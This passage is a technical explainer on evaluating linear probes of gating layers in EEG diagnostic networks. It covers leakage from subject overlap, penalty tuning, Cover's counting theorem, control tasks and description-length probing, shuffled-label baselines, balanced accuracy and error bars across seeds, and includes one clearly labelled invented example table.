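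Scores can be greatly inflated when the same people appear in both the training and test sets. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes models that scored above 95% with this overlap and about 60% on new people. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* compared the two ways of splitting across six families of models, using recordings from 121 children. Conventional classifiers on hand-designed frequency features lost more than 24 percentage points when no child appeared in both sets. A small convolutional network still reached 72.7% on new children. A gate probe is more like the conventional classifiers, because it is also a simple classifier on a short list of summary numbers. Their drop shows that using a simple classifier does not by itself prevent inflated scores.

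The largest comparison, *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), covers more than 100,000 trained models. It recommends splitting by person unless the model only has to work for people whose data it was trained on, as with a brain-computer interface that its owner calibrates. A diagnostic test has to work for new people, so its data should be split by person.

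### Other ways for the answer to leak

Splitting the data by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets, prevents the biggest source of leakage in clinical EEG. When the question is about changes within one person, leakage can also occur if windows from the same recording end up in both sets. Windows often overlap, so if each lasts five seconds and a new one starts every 2.5 seconds, neighbours share half their data. Windows that don't overlap can still look alike. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that trials recorded close together share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the person's background state, and advises splitting the data at the boundaries between subjects, sessions or blocks.

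*CoupleFlow* (2026) measured how much this matters for models that use EEG to identify which of two voices a listener is attending to. Accuracy rose by at most 2.0 points when training and test trials shared stories but each trial stayed entirely on one side of the split. It rose by 16.7 to 31.5 points when windows from the same trial appeared on both sides, even though the test windows came from the last 10% of each trial and the training windows from earlier in it. Holding out only the end of each recording is therefore less safe than holding out whole recordings.

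The network's own training data are easier to overlook, because a gate probe involves two rounds of training. The gating layer learned from its training patients' diagnoses and may have fitted some of those patients individually. Its gates could then separate them much better than they separate new patients. Even if these patients are carefully split into two groups, one to train the probe and one to test it, the score can still be too high, because the labels of both groups shaped the gates. The patients used to test the probe must therefore be new to the network as well. The validation patients are not quite new either, because the network's training stops when the score on them no longer improves.

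Pretraining is less of a concern in the Alzheimer's case because CodeBrain learned without diagnoses, and Wang and colleagues state that their private recordings were not in any pretraining data.

Preparing the data can also leak information about the test people. Calculating a gate's mean and standard deviation from everyone usually has a small effect, because it doesn't use the labels. Using everyone's data to choose the gates that best separate the classes is much more dangerous. With 20 patients, 20 controls and 58 gates of pure noise, the largest group difference on any gate will typically be about 0.8 standard deviations by luck, and a threshold on that gate will classify roughly 66% of these 40 people correctly. Cross-validating the probe afterwards doesn't fix this, because the held-out people's data were already used to choose the gate, so the selection has to be repeated inside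 each training fold.

The same applies to any setting the analyst tunes on the test score, such as the strength of the penalty, the layer to probe, the threshold for a binary pattern, or the choice between logits and gate values. Reporting the best of ten versions on the test set gives a score that is too high, even if every version had a clean split. The analyst needs to tune these settings on a separate validation group of people or fix them in advance.

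A grouped split doesn't remove other differences between the classes. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) describes KaraOne, a public dataset in which people imagined saying either words or single speech sounds. A decoder could distinguish word prompts from sound prompts with 83.7% accuracy, so any comparison between classes with different shares of words could succeed without decoding speech. In one comparison, a significant gain of 2.9 points over chance disappeared when the analysis used only the speech sounds. Similarly, if the Alzheimer's patients and controls differed in age, splitting by person wouldn't remove that difference, because it would appear among new people too.

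The labels can cause a similar problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into a language model's written reasoning and trained probes on its hidden states to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. At first they assigned these labels partly by searching for keywords such as "wait". Some of the inserted errors contained such words, so the labels partly reflected the type of error, and the probe scored 99.9%. When another language model judged the cases instead, the same type of probe on the same hidden states scored 75.0%.

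Jia and Mu also grouped their data by question, since each question produced several altered versions. Scores without the grouping differed by at most 2 points. So shared groups don't always inflate a score, and the size of the effect depends on how recognisable the groups are. In EEG the effect will probably often be large, since gates can identify the right person out of 250 nearly a third of the time.

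### A split grouped by person

For a network like the Alzheimer's classifier, a safe procedure has six steps:

1. Give each person an identifier and attach it to all their recordings, sessions and windows. For text, use the document or the original question.
2. Before training the network, divide the people into training, validation and test sets. Keep the proportions of each diagnosis similar, and where possible those of age and recording site.
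3. Train the network, freeze it and switch it to evaluation mode. Record the gate logits for every unaltered window in 32-bit format, along with the person's identifier, and calculate the gate values from them.
4. Fit the probe on the training people. Calculate the means and standard deviations for scaling from these people only, and do the same for any selection of gates. Use the validation people to choose the strength of the penalty.
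5. Score the probe once on the test people.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with rounded, noisy and binary gates. Then split the windows at random, ignoring who they came from, and fit the probe again. The difference between this score and the one from step 5 gives an estimate of how much recognising people would have added.

If the gating layer has overfitted to individual people in the training set, its gates will separate the classes unusually well there, and the probe fitted in step 4 may learn weights that work poorly on new people. The test score would then be too low. A large drop in the probe's score from the training people to the validation people is a warning sign, and fitting the probe on the validation people instead would show whether it does better.

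A single test set may also contain very few people. The two-class Alzheimer's test had 1,535 windows, but at the cohort's average of about 155 windows per person, they would come from only about ten people. Any error bar has to reflect the number of people, which means resampling people rather than windows. With so few people, it is better to rotate the test set so that everyone is in it once, either several people at a time (grouped k-fold cross-validation) or one at a time (leave-one-subject-out cross-validation).

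For a gate probe, rotating the test set means retraining the gating layer for every fold as well, because gates from a network trained on a person's diagnosis can't fairly test the probe on that person. This is practical in the EEG design because CodeBrain stays frozen, so its features need computing only once, and each fold retrains just the small head and the probe.

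## Limiting the probe's capacity and running controls

Splitting the data by person prevents the probe from raising its test score by memorising individuals. The score still depends on how flexible the probe is and on how much class information the gates would carry if the gating layer had learned nothing. Analysts limit the probe's flexibility mainly by penalising large weights, and they run control probes to account for this baseline information.

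### The penalty and how to choose it

Take n examples with gate vectors g_i and labels y_i, where 1 means patient and 0 means control. Regularised logistic regression minimises

J(w, b) = −Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)] + (λ/2) Σ w_j²

with p_i = σ(w·g_i + b). The first sum is the total cross-entropy. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. The offset b usually carries no penalty. Some software asks for C = 1/λ instead, so that a larger C means a weaker penalty.

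Without the penalty, the fit may have no solution. Suppose the data are one patient and one control, with a single standardised gate that is +1 for the patient and −1 for the control. With b = 0, the loss per person falls from 0.31 at a weight of 1 to 0.05 at a weight of 3, and it keeps falling however large the weight gets. With λ = 1, the best weight is about 0.67, and the probe gives each person's true class a probability of 66%. With λ = 0.01, the best weight is about 3.9 and the probability is 98%.

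A value of λ that worked on one dataset may be wrong for another, because the first sum grows with the number of examples and the penalty doesn't. Cutting each EEG recording into 155 windows multiplies the first sum by about 155 without adding any people, so the penalty is effectively 155 times weaker.

Inner cross-validation, also called nested cross-validation, chooses λ using only the people outside the test set. The analyst divides these people into perhaps five groups. For each λ on a wide grid, such as powers of ten from 0.0001 to 10,000, the analyst fits the probe on four groups and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been scored once. The analyst then picks the λ with the lowest average cross-entropy. Balanced accuracy is a rougher criterion here because it changes in large steps when there are few people. With the chosen λ, the analyst refits the probe on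 everyone outside the test set and scores it once on the test people. If the test set also rotates, the analyst repeats the whole search for each test fold, and the chosen λ may differ between folds.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, chose the penalty this way for a probe on a language model's hidden states. The probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could fit its training data perfectly even if there was no signal.

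With a gate probe, the gating layer must also be trained without the people in the held-out inner group. Otherwise the inner scores will be too good for every λ, and the search may select a penalty that works badly for new people. With five outer and five inner folds, retraining the gating layer for every split means training a small head 30 times. Choosing λ on a separate validation group, as in the six-step procedure above, avoids this repeated training.

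### Why "linear" does not mean "weak"

A probe with 58 weights and an offset sounds too simple to memorise much. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact amount. Take N points in general position, which for 58 gates means that no 59 of them lie on one flat boundary. There are 2^N ways to give the points two labels. As Cover and Efron state the result, the number of these labellings that a linear rule with d adjustable weights can reproduce is exactly

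C(N, d) = 2 Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

The offset counts as a weight, so d = 59 here. Up to N = 59, the sum covers every term and C(N, d) = 2^N, so the probe can separate any labelling. For N = 108, the number of people in the Alzheimer's cohort, the share of labellings it can separate equals the probability of at most 58 heads in 107 tosses of a fair coin. The average number of heads is 53.5 and the standard deviation is 5.17, so the share is about 83%. The normal approximation in the lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives 83.2%.

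| Number of points | Share of random labellings that 58 gates and an offset can separate |
| --- | --- |
| 59 or fewer | 100% |
| 80 | more than 99.9% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 108 | 83% |
| 118 | 50% |
| 125 | 26% |
| 150 | 0.4% |

A linear probe can perfectly fit exactly half of all possible two-class labelings when there are twice as many points as weights, and this share drops quickly as points are added. A perfect training score is therefore little evidence of class information when the training set has fewer than about 100 people.

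Having thousands of windows may not solve this, because windows from one person share a label and their gate vectors may lie close together. No linear probe could separate random labels on 1,500 scattered points. But if each person's windows form a tight cluster, separating the windows is hardly more difficult than separating the people, and the number to look up in the table is the number of people.

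Memorising these clusters inflates the test score only when the same people appear in both the training and test sets. With 50 people and random labels, a probe could score close to 100% on a random split of the windows. If the analyst trains it on 40 people and tests it on the other ten, it still fits the 40 perfectly, but its expected score on the ten is 50%.

When the data are split by person, too much capacity doesn't raise the expected test score. If there is a real signal, it usually lowers the score, because the probe fits some of its weights to quirks of the training people. With so few test people, a probe can still score well by luck. If each of ten people has an even chance of being classified correctly, eight or more will be classified correctly about 5% of the time.

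A gate probe's real capacity is below Cover's figure for two reasons. First, gates that rise and fall together don't provide 58 independent directions, so real gate vectors may be far from general position. Second, the theorem counts every boundary, however narrow the gap it passes through between the points. Separating points across a narrow gap takes large weights, which the penalty discourages.

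### Control tasks

A direct way to measure a probe's capacity is to train it on arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

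| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP score almost the same on the real task. The control task shows that the MLP could have got most of its score by memorising words. The linear probe can also memorise a lot, since its roughly 46,000 weights were enough to learn 71% of a random dictionary. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. A suitable weight penalty could also help. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

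For a gate probe on medical data, the natural equivalent of a word is a person, so the control task gives each person a random diagnosis. But Hewitt and Liang's control depends on the same words appearing in the training and test sets. They point out that the best possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. When the data are split by person, that share is zero, so even a powerful probe will score about 50% on the control task, and selectivity is the real score minus chance. To measure memorisation, the analyst has to split the windows at random for the control, or assign the random labels to something that both sets share, such as the recording site.

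A high control score can also come from information in the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that seemed to be the least selective on the control task, with 74.5% on random tags, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that the representation can't help with random labels, so the control score depends only on the probe. That assumption is doubtful for gates, because a probe can easily learn a random label for each person if the gates identify people well, and the earlier TUAB figures showed that they can. A high control score may therefore be due as much to gates that identify people as to a powerful probe.

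Researchers still use selectivity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the word-based version as Hewitt and Liang designed it, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the standard answer to doubts about a probe's capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut, a hidden state's position in a language model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a state from that reasoning into the model will recover the answer. Early states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position.

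The study therefore uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position predicts success as well as before but nothing else does. The control probes keep the penalty chosen for the real probe of the same fold, which prevents a difference in tuning from looking like a difference in information. Compared with the second control, all 50 probes at the main layers did better, by 0.284 on average in one model and 0.263 in the other. (The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance.)

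This second control works well with clinical data, including data split by person. If one hospital supplied most of the patients and another most of the control participants, the analyst can shuffle diagnoses within each hospital. A probe that only detects the hospital will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Description length and the case for stronger probes

Selectivity compares final accuracies. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also measure how much effort it takes to reach them. They imagine a sender who knows all the representations and labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The score is the number of bits that the sender needs to transmit the labels. In the version that is easier to run, the online code, the labels go out in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any help,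 both sides train the same probe on it, the probe's predictions make the next block cheaper to send, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels, from a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K the number of classes. Suppose there are 64 people with one average gate vector each. The first eight labels cost 8 bits. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 for the next eight people, 0.8 for the next 16 and 0.9 for the last 32, these blocks cost 4.1, 5.2 and 4.9 bits. The total is about 22 bits, compared with 64 for sending the labels directly. Random labels would cost 64 bits or more, because no earlier block helps with a later one. The blocks should contain whole people, since the formula treats examples as independent and windows from one person are not.

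Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a two-layer MLP. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the MLP was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the real tags had a shorter description length, taking 173 kilobits to send compared with 302 for the random tags. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

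Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a label T, any probe gives a lower limit:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's cross-entropy on new data)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing R, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. If a linear probe on the gates has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits and an MLP has 0.4, the gates hold at least 0.4 bits of information about the label by the linear probe's estimate and at least 0.6 by the MLP's. The better probe gives the tighter lower bound, so Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to limit a probe's capacity. They also reject the distinction between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

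The argument is sound for the question it answers. It doesn't justify choosing a large probe that overfits, because only the cross-entropy on new people counts, and with a hundred people an MLP may well do worse than a linear probe. They also acknowledge an awkward consequence of their theory, which is that no layer can contain more information than the original input, by the data-processing inequality. A gate probe is interesting because it can show how accessible the information is, and a limited probe makes sense for that purpose.

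Their replacement for control tasks, the control function, is useful either way. It reduces the representation to something simpler, and the gain is the information that the full representation adds. When they reduced the hidden states of BERT, another language model, to the identity of the word, the full states gave higher estimates of the information about part of speech in only five of 11 languages. For gates, an obvious control function is the average of all 58. If a probe on that average has a cross-entropy of 0.7 bits and the full probe has 0.4, the pattern across channels adds about 0.3 bits to the information in the overall level. This comparison would help settle whether the Alzheimer's probe depended on which channels were open or only on how open they were overall.

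### Four controls for a gate probe

Shuffling the labels by person tests whether the score could be luck. The analyst reassigns the diagnoses among people, gives all of a person's windows the new label, and repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of λ. After doing this a few hundred times, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

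so 200 shuffles can't give a value below 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffling individual windows would be a serious mistake. With 1,535 test windows, scores on window-shuffled labels vary by only about 1.3 points around 50%. With ten test people whose windows stay together, they can vary by about 16 points. A score of 65% would be almost 12 standard deviations above chance by the first method and less than one by the second.

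The analyst can also shuffle the diagnoses before training the gating layer and use the same shuffled labels for the probe. This is slower but catches an error that the ordinary shuffle misses. If some people in the test set were also in the network's training set, the new gates would fit their false diagnoses, and the probe would score well on meaningless labels. A clean pipeline should give a score near 50%.

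An untrained gate shows how much of the probe's score is possible without training the gate. The analyst attaches a gating layer with random weights to the same frozen backbone, records its gates and fits the same probe. These gates are random functions of informative features, so they can separate the classes well. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3%, only 0.9 points below the trained layer. In a similar comparison, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.8% with the trained layer and 95.7% with a random one, but the description lengths were further apart, at 192 and 294 kilobits. If trained and untrained gates score about the same, the probe gives no evidence that the network learned to select differently for patients and controls. Several random gating layers are better than one, because a single layer may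 score unusually high by chance. The gates also need standardising, because random weights often leave them all close to 0.5.

A linear probe on the backbone's features tests whether the classes were already easy to separate before the gating layer. If it does as well as the gate probe, they were, and the gates may only preserve that separation. If the gate probe does clearly better, either the gating layer has made the classes easier to separate or information has leaked. The feature probe has many more inputs than the gate probe, so it needs its own λ. For the Alzheimer's task, the closest available figure is the 75.2% that Wang and colleagues report for a linear classifier on the same backbone, though they used a different training procedure.

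Finally, training an MLP probe alongside the linear one tests whether a linear boundary misses class information. With one hidden layer of ten units, the MLP has 601 parameters, compared with 59 for the linear probe. If both probes score the same, the linear one is enough. If the MLP does much better on new people, the class difference is nonlinear, as it would be if the classes differed only in the correlations between gates. The MLP needs its own shuffled and untrained controls because its greater flexibility affects the control scores too.

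### Two studies from 2026

Avinash's probe on a mixture-of-experts model identified a prompt's type with 92.5 ± 6.1% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. The probe had 1,024 inputs (64 experts in each of 16 layers) and only 80 prompts, so by Cover's theorem it could separate almost any labelling of its training prompts, and only the cross-validated score is informative. He scaled the inputs using only each fold's training prompts, which avoids one kind of leakage.

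He also ran two baselines. One permuted the experts within each layer. The permutation has to differ between prompts to have any effect, since renaming the experts the same way for every prompt would leave the similarities and the probe unchanged. The other, a load-balancing baseline, simulated a router that chose experts at random while keeping each layer's real total number of selections. Routers are often trained with a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, which alone makes any two prompts look somewhat alike. Real prompts of the same type were more similar to each other than prompts in this baseline were (0.84 on average, where 1 is identical), and real prompts of different types were less similar (0.62).

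Avinash uses these two baselines to test the similarities but reports neither for the classifier. Shuffling the prompt labels would have given the missing null distribution, although with chance at 25% the result would hardly be in doubt. The lack of a baseline using only the text is more serious. Code, mathematics, stories and factual questions use different words, so a classifier that counted words might do just as well. An untrained router on the same hidden states would show whether the learned routing added anything.

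We can also infer little about individual experts from the high score. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied a version of the same model. For each expert, they took the 20 features of the hidden state that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert that handled only one subject would have all 20 in one group. In the deepest layer they tested, each expert's features fell into 10.8 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. They also found that routing varied little between subsets of a large text collection.

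Both results can be true because a linear probe adds up small differences. Suppose 100 experts each differ between two types of prompt by 0.3 standard deviations, independently of one another. The best threshold on a single expert would be right 56% of the time, and the best weighted sum of all 100 would be right 93%.

Jalal-Kamali's study includes a shuffled-label baseline, which Avinash's lacks. He gave Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values. The model answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. He then trained a probe to predict whether the model would ask one, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at the first layer to a peak of 0.866. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffled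 sets.

For the control, Jalal-Kamali gave the same prompts to a model with one billion parameters and trained an identical probe on its hidden states, with the large model's behaviour as the labels. The small model had not produced those responses, but its probe still reached 0.72, recovering 22 of the 37 points by which the main probe beat chance. Ambiguous requests tend to get clarifying questions, and any competent model represents how ambiguous a request is. He adds that some of the remaining points may come from the large model representing the prompt in more detail.

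Shuffling the labels could not have revealed this. With 100 prompts, scores on shuffled labels typically vary by about 5 points, so a score of 0.72 would probably have passed the same test easily. Shuffling rules out luck, but it can't distinguish regularities the network has learned to select from those already in the input. For EEG gates, a similar control would be a network trained for another diagnosis, such as depression. If its gates separated Alzheimer's patients from controls almost as well, the probe would be picking up general differences between the recordings, and the result could be explained without assuming that the original network had learned to select for Alzheimer's.

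### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each column is a different network for the same two-class diagnosis. Every score is balanced accuracy on held-out people, with each of the 60 people held out in turn.

| Probe | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, trained gates | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| MLP, trained gates | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
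| Linear, labels shuffled for the probe only (95th percentile) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Linear, labels shuffled before training the gates (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Linear, untrained gates | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| MLP, untrained gates | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Linear, backbone features | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Networks A, B and C all score 0.90 and pass the ordinary shuffle. Only network A's score supports the claim that training produced gates that differ by diagnosis. In network B, random gates do as well as the trained ones and the backbone's features do slightly better, so the 0.90 reflects information in the backbone. In network C, the gates predict false diagnoses with 0.88 accuracy, most likely because people in the test set were also in the network's training set. The analyst should discard network C's 0.90 until the split is fixed.

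Network D would appear to fail if the analyst ran only the linear probe, because its score of 0.58 is within the range obtained with shuffled labels. The MLP probe's score of 0.85 suggests that the network's gates do differ between patients and controls, in a way that no linear boundary can capture. The analyst should also run the MLP on shuffled labels before accepting that conclusion.

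## Reporting balanced accuracy across seeds

Each 0.90 in the invented table came from one trained network and 60 people. A new seed or a new group of people would give a different score, so a published result needs error bars for both. It should also use balanced accuracy, which a probe can't raise by always predicting the more common class.

### From a confusion matrix to one number

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gave each answer for each true class. The test set that Wang and colleagues used for cerebrovascular disease has 1,384 windows from patients and 413 from normal controls. Suppose a probe gave these (invented) answers:

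| True class | Answered "disease" | Answered "normal" | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease (1,384 windows) | 1,107 | 277 | 80.0% |
| Normal (413 windows) | 165 | 248 | 60.0% |

The probe's accuracy is (1,107 + 248)/1,797, or 75.4%, which is lower than the 77.0% from answering "disease" every time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' recalls, is (80.0 + 60.0)/2 = 70.0% for the probe and (100 + 0)/2 = 50% for the constant answer. It counts each normal window 3.35 times as much as a disease window to make up for there being fewer normal windows.

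With K classes, the formula is

BA = (1/K) Σ c_k/n_k

where n_k is the number of examples in class k and c_k is the number of those that the classifier got right. If a classifier ignores its input and answers class k with probability q_k, its expected recall for that class is q_k. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average is 1/K. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2020 tutorial on performance measures, recommends the metric partly because this chance level stays the same however unequal the classes are.

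A balanced accuracy of exactly 1/K, where K is the number of classes, is suspicious. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, BENDR scored 16.7 ± 0.0% over three seeds on a task with six types of EEG event. A model that gave every window the same answer would get this score on every seed, so the lack of spread more likely indicates failure than reliability.

The average can also hide large differences between classes. On a four-class task, recalls of 90%, 30%, 20% and 14% give a balanced accuracy of 38.5%, and so does a recall of 38.5% for every class. The results table should therefore include each class's recall. If a class has no examples in the test set, its recall is 0/0 and balanced accuracy is undefined, as *The Dutch Draw* (2022) notes for two classes. This can happen later if resampling removes a class by accident.

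### The threshold, AUC and log loss

Logistic regression gives a probability p of disease, and most software predicts "disease" when p is above 0.5. If the probabilities are correct, this threshold maximizes plain accuracy but not balanced accuracy. Let π be the share of disease windows. The expected balanced accuracy increases in proportion to p/π for predicting "disease" and (1 − p)/(1 − π) for predicting "normal". The first is larger when p > π, so the best threshold is π, which is 0.77 for the cerebrovascular data.

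An analyst can either move the threshold or keep it at 0.5 and weight the classes equally in the fit. In an example from *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), weighting raised balanced accuracy from 0.57 to 0.69 but lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.68. Like any other setting, the threshold or weights have to be chosen using data from the people in the training set. The choice hardly matters for the two-class Alzheimer's test set because its classes are almost equal in size (751 and 784 windows).

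The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful when a probe ranks people well but its probabilities are all too high or too low. If every patient gets a probability between 0.30 and 0.45 and every control gets one below 0.25, the probe classifies everyone as a control at a threshold of 0.5. Balanced accuracy is then 50%, while the AUC is 1. This can happen if the gates are more open overall in the test people than in the training people, and reporting both measures would reveal it.

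A probe's AUC can be higher than its balanced accuracy. Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, trained a linear probe to predict when VGGT, a network that reconstructs scenes from photographs, had misjudged the camera positions. The probe had an AUC of 93.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 87.6% of the failures and was right in 87.5% of all cases, so its balanced accuracy was about 87.5%. Readers who compare one study's AUC with another's balanced accuracy will therefore tend to favour the study that reports AUC.

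Log loss, the average cross-entropy on the test data, measures how much probability a model gives the correct class. On the six-class EEG task, the linear head and the gated head without a bottleneck had almost the same balanced accuracy (46.7% and 46.8%), but Wang and colleagues report log losses of 0.895 and 1.220. The geometric mean probability of the correct class was therefore 0.41 for the linear head and 0.30 for the gated head, so the gated head was more often confidently wrong. Ordinary log loss averages over windows, which lets the common classes dominate. Averaging within each class first avoids this.

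### What "across seeds" has to mean

A probe's score can vary for at least four reasons:

- The network seed sets the gating layer's initial weights, the order of the training data and the random draws of z.
- The probe seed sets the probe's starting point.
- The split decides which people train the network and the probe and which people test them.
- The sample of people is the group that the study happened to recruit.

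The probe seed should make almost no difference. The fit is convex and the weights carry a penalty, so every starting point leads to the same probe, apart from small differences if the solver stops early. Running the probe with five seeds on one network's gates will therefore give nearly identical scores, and the tiny error bar will not measure variation between trained networks. The probe seed does matter if the probe is an MLP or if the procedure for choosing λ assigns people to inner folds at random. To measure variation across seeds, the analyst has to retrain the gating layer with each seed and fit a new probe to each network's gates.

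Papers don't always make it obvious whether their seeds vary the probe or the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, to test whether it represents its future moves. They used five initialisation seeds per probe and plotted error bars of one standard deviation. All the probes were for the same trained network, so the bars describe variation in fitting the probe. One network is enough to support their claim that such a network can learn to plan, but it is no evidence that networks trained with other seeds do the same.

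*Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) uses three seeds, each of which can change the choice of training examples, the initial values and the training order, so the spread across seeds mixes the effects of the split and the training run. For the Alzheimer's probe, Wang and colleagues give a single count of test windows for all three seeds, which suggests that they kept the split fixed. If so, the spread comes from network training alone.

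Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, estimated such sources separately for small agents that search for an object on a map. He trained 30 seeds of each of two designs and replayed every trained agent three times on the same maps. For gate probes, people take the place of maps, and there is no replay noise because a frozen network gives the same gates every time. With S networks and P people, his formula becomes

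Var(average score) = σ_N²/S + σ_P²/P + σ_NP²/(S P)

Here σ_N is the spread between networks, σ_P is the spread between easy and difficult people, and σ_NP covers people who are easy for one network and difficult for another. With invented values of 4, 30 and 20 points, the standard error of the average is:

| Networks | People | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 7.5 points |
| 30 | 20 | 6.8 points |
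| 3 | 200 | 3.2 points |

Training ten times as many networks barely helps, because they are all tested on the same 20 people. But when two methods are compared on the same people, the σ_P term cancels, and extra seeds help more.

Which source of variance is larger depends on the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with different seeds and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. Sampling variance is low on a benchmark with many independent questions, but it will often be the larger of the two on a clinical test set with 10 or 20 people.

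### Three scores and their interval

The Alzheimer's probes scored 0.948, 0.979 and 0.888. Their mean is 0.938 and their standard deviation is 0.046, which gives a standard error of 0.046/√3 = 0.027. For three values, a 95% t-interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side of the mean:

0.938 ± 4.30 × 0.027 = 0.82 to 1.05

Balanced accuracy can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is impossible. The t-interval is symmetric, but scores near a ceiling have more room to fall than to rise. Working on the logit scale fixes this. The three logits are 2.90, 3.84 and 2.07, with a mean of 2.94 and an interval from 0.74 to 5.14. Converting the limits back gives 0.68 to 0.99. The centre becomes 0.95 because the average of the logits isn't the logit of the average. (The method fails if any score is exactly 1, since its logit is infinite.)

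Even 0.68 is well above chance, so the result is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. But the interval only applies to new networks tested on the same people, and it doesn't correct for any leakage in the split.

A standard deviation computed from three seeds is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 4.6 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.4 to 29 points. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls three seeds the minimum for separating sources of variance and warns that the resulting estimates are imprecise. On nine of its 34 metrics, including some based on probes, a different method ranked first with each of the three seeds.

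The size of the seed effect varies widely between measures. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), David Picard found in 2021 that an image classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across 50 seeds, with 0.5 points between the best and worst. He considered this worrying because researchers treat a gain of 0.5 points on that benchmark as significant. The 2026 study measured the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the model's answer, and found a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds. A spread measured on another task or metric is therefore of little use for estimating a gate probe's spread.

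*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a rule for comparing two systems trained once each. Their scores must differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2, since both scores vary) to exceed what seed variation would normally produce. With the Alzheimer's standard deviation of 4.6 points, two gating designs would have to differ by almost 13 points. The paper estimates its own spread from six runs and still describes its thresholds as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

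One seed can be enough for a claim about a single trained network. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for quantities that many samples within one run can estimate precisely, but not for small gains from training or for claims of stability. By the same reasoning, testing one network on enough people can show that its own gates differ by diagnosis, but not that the design usually learns such gates.

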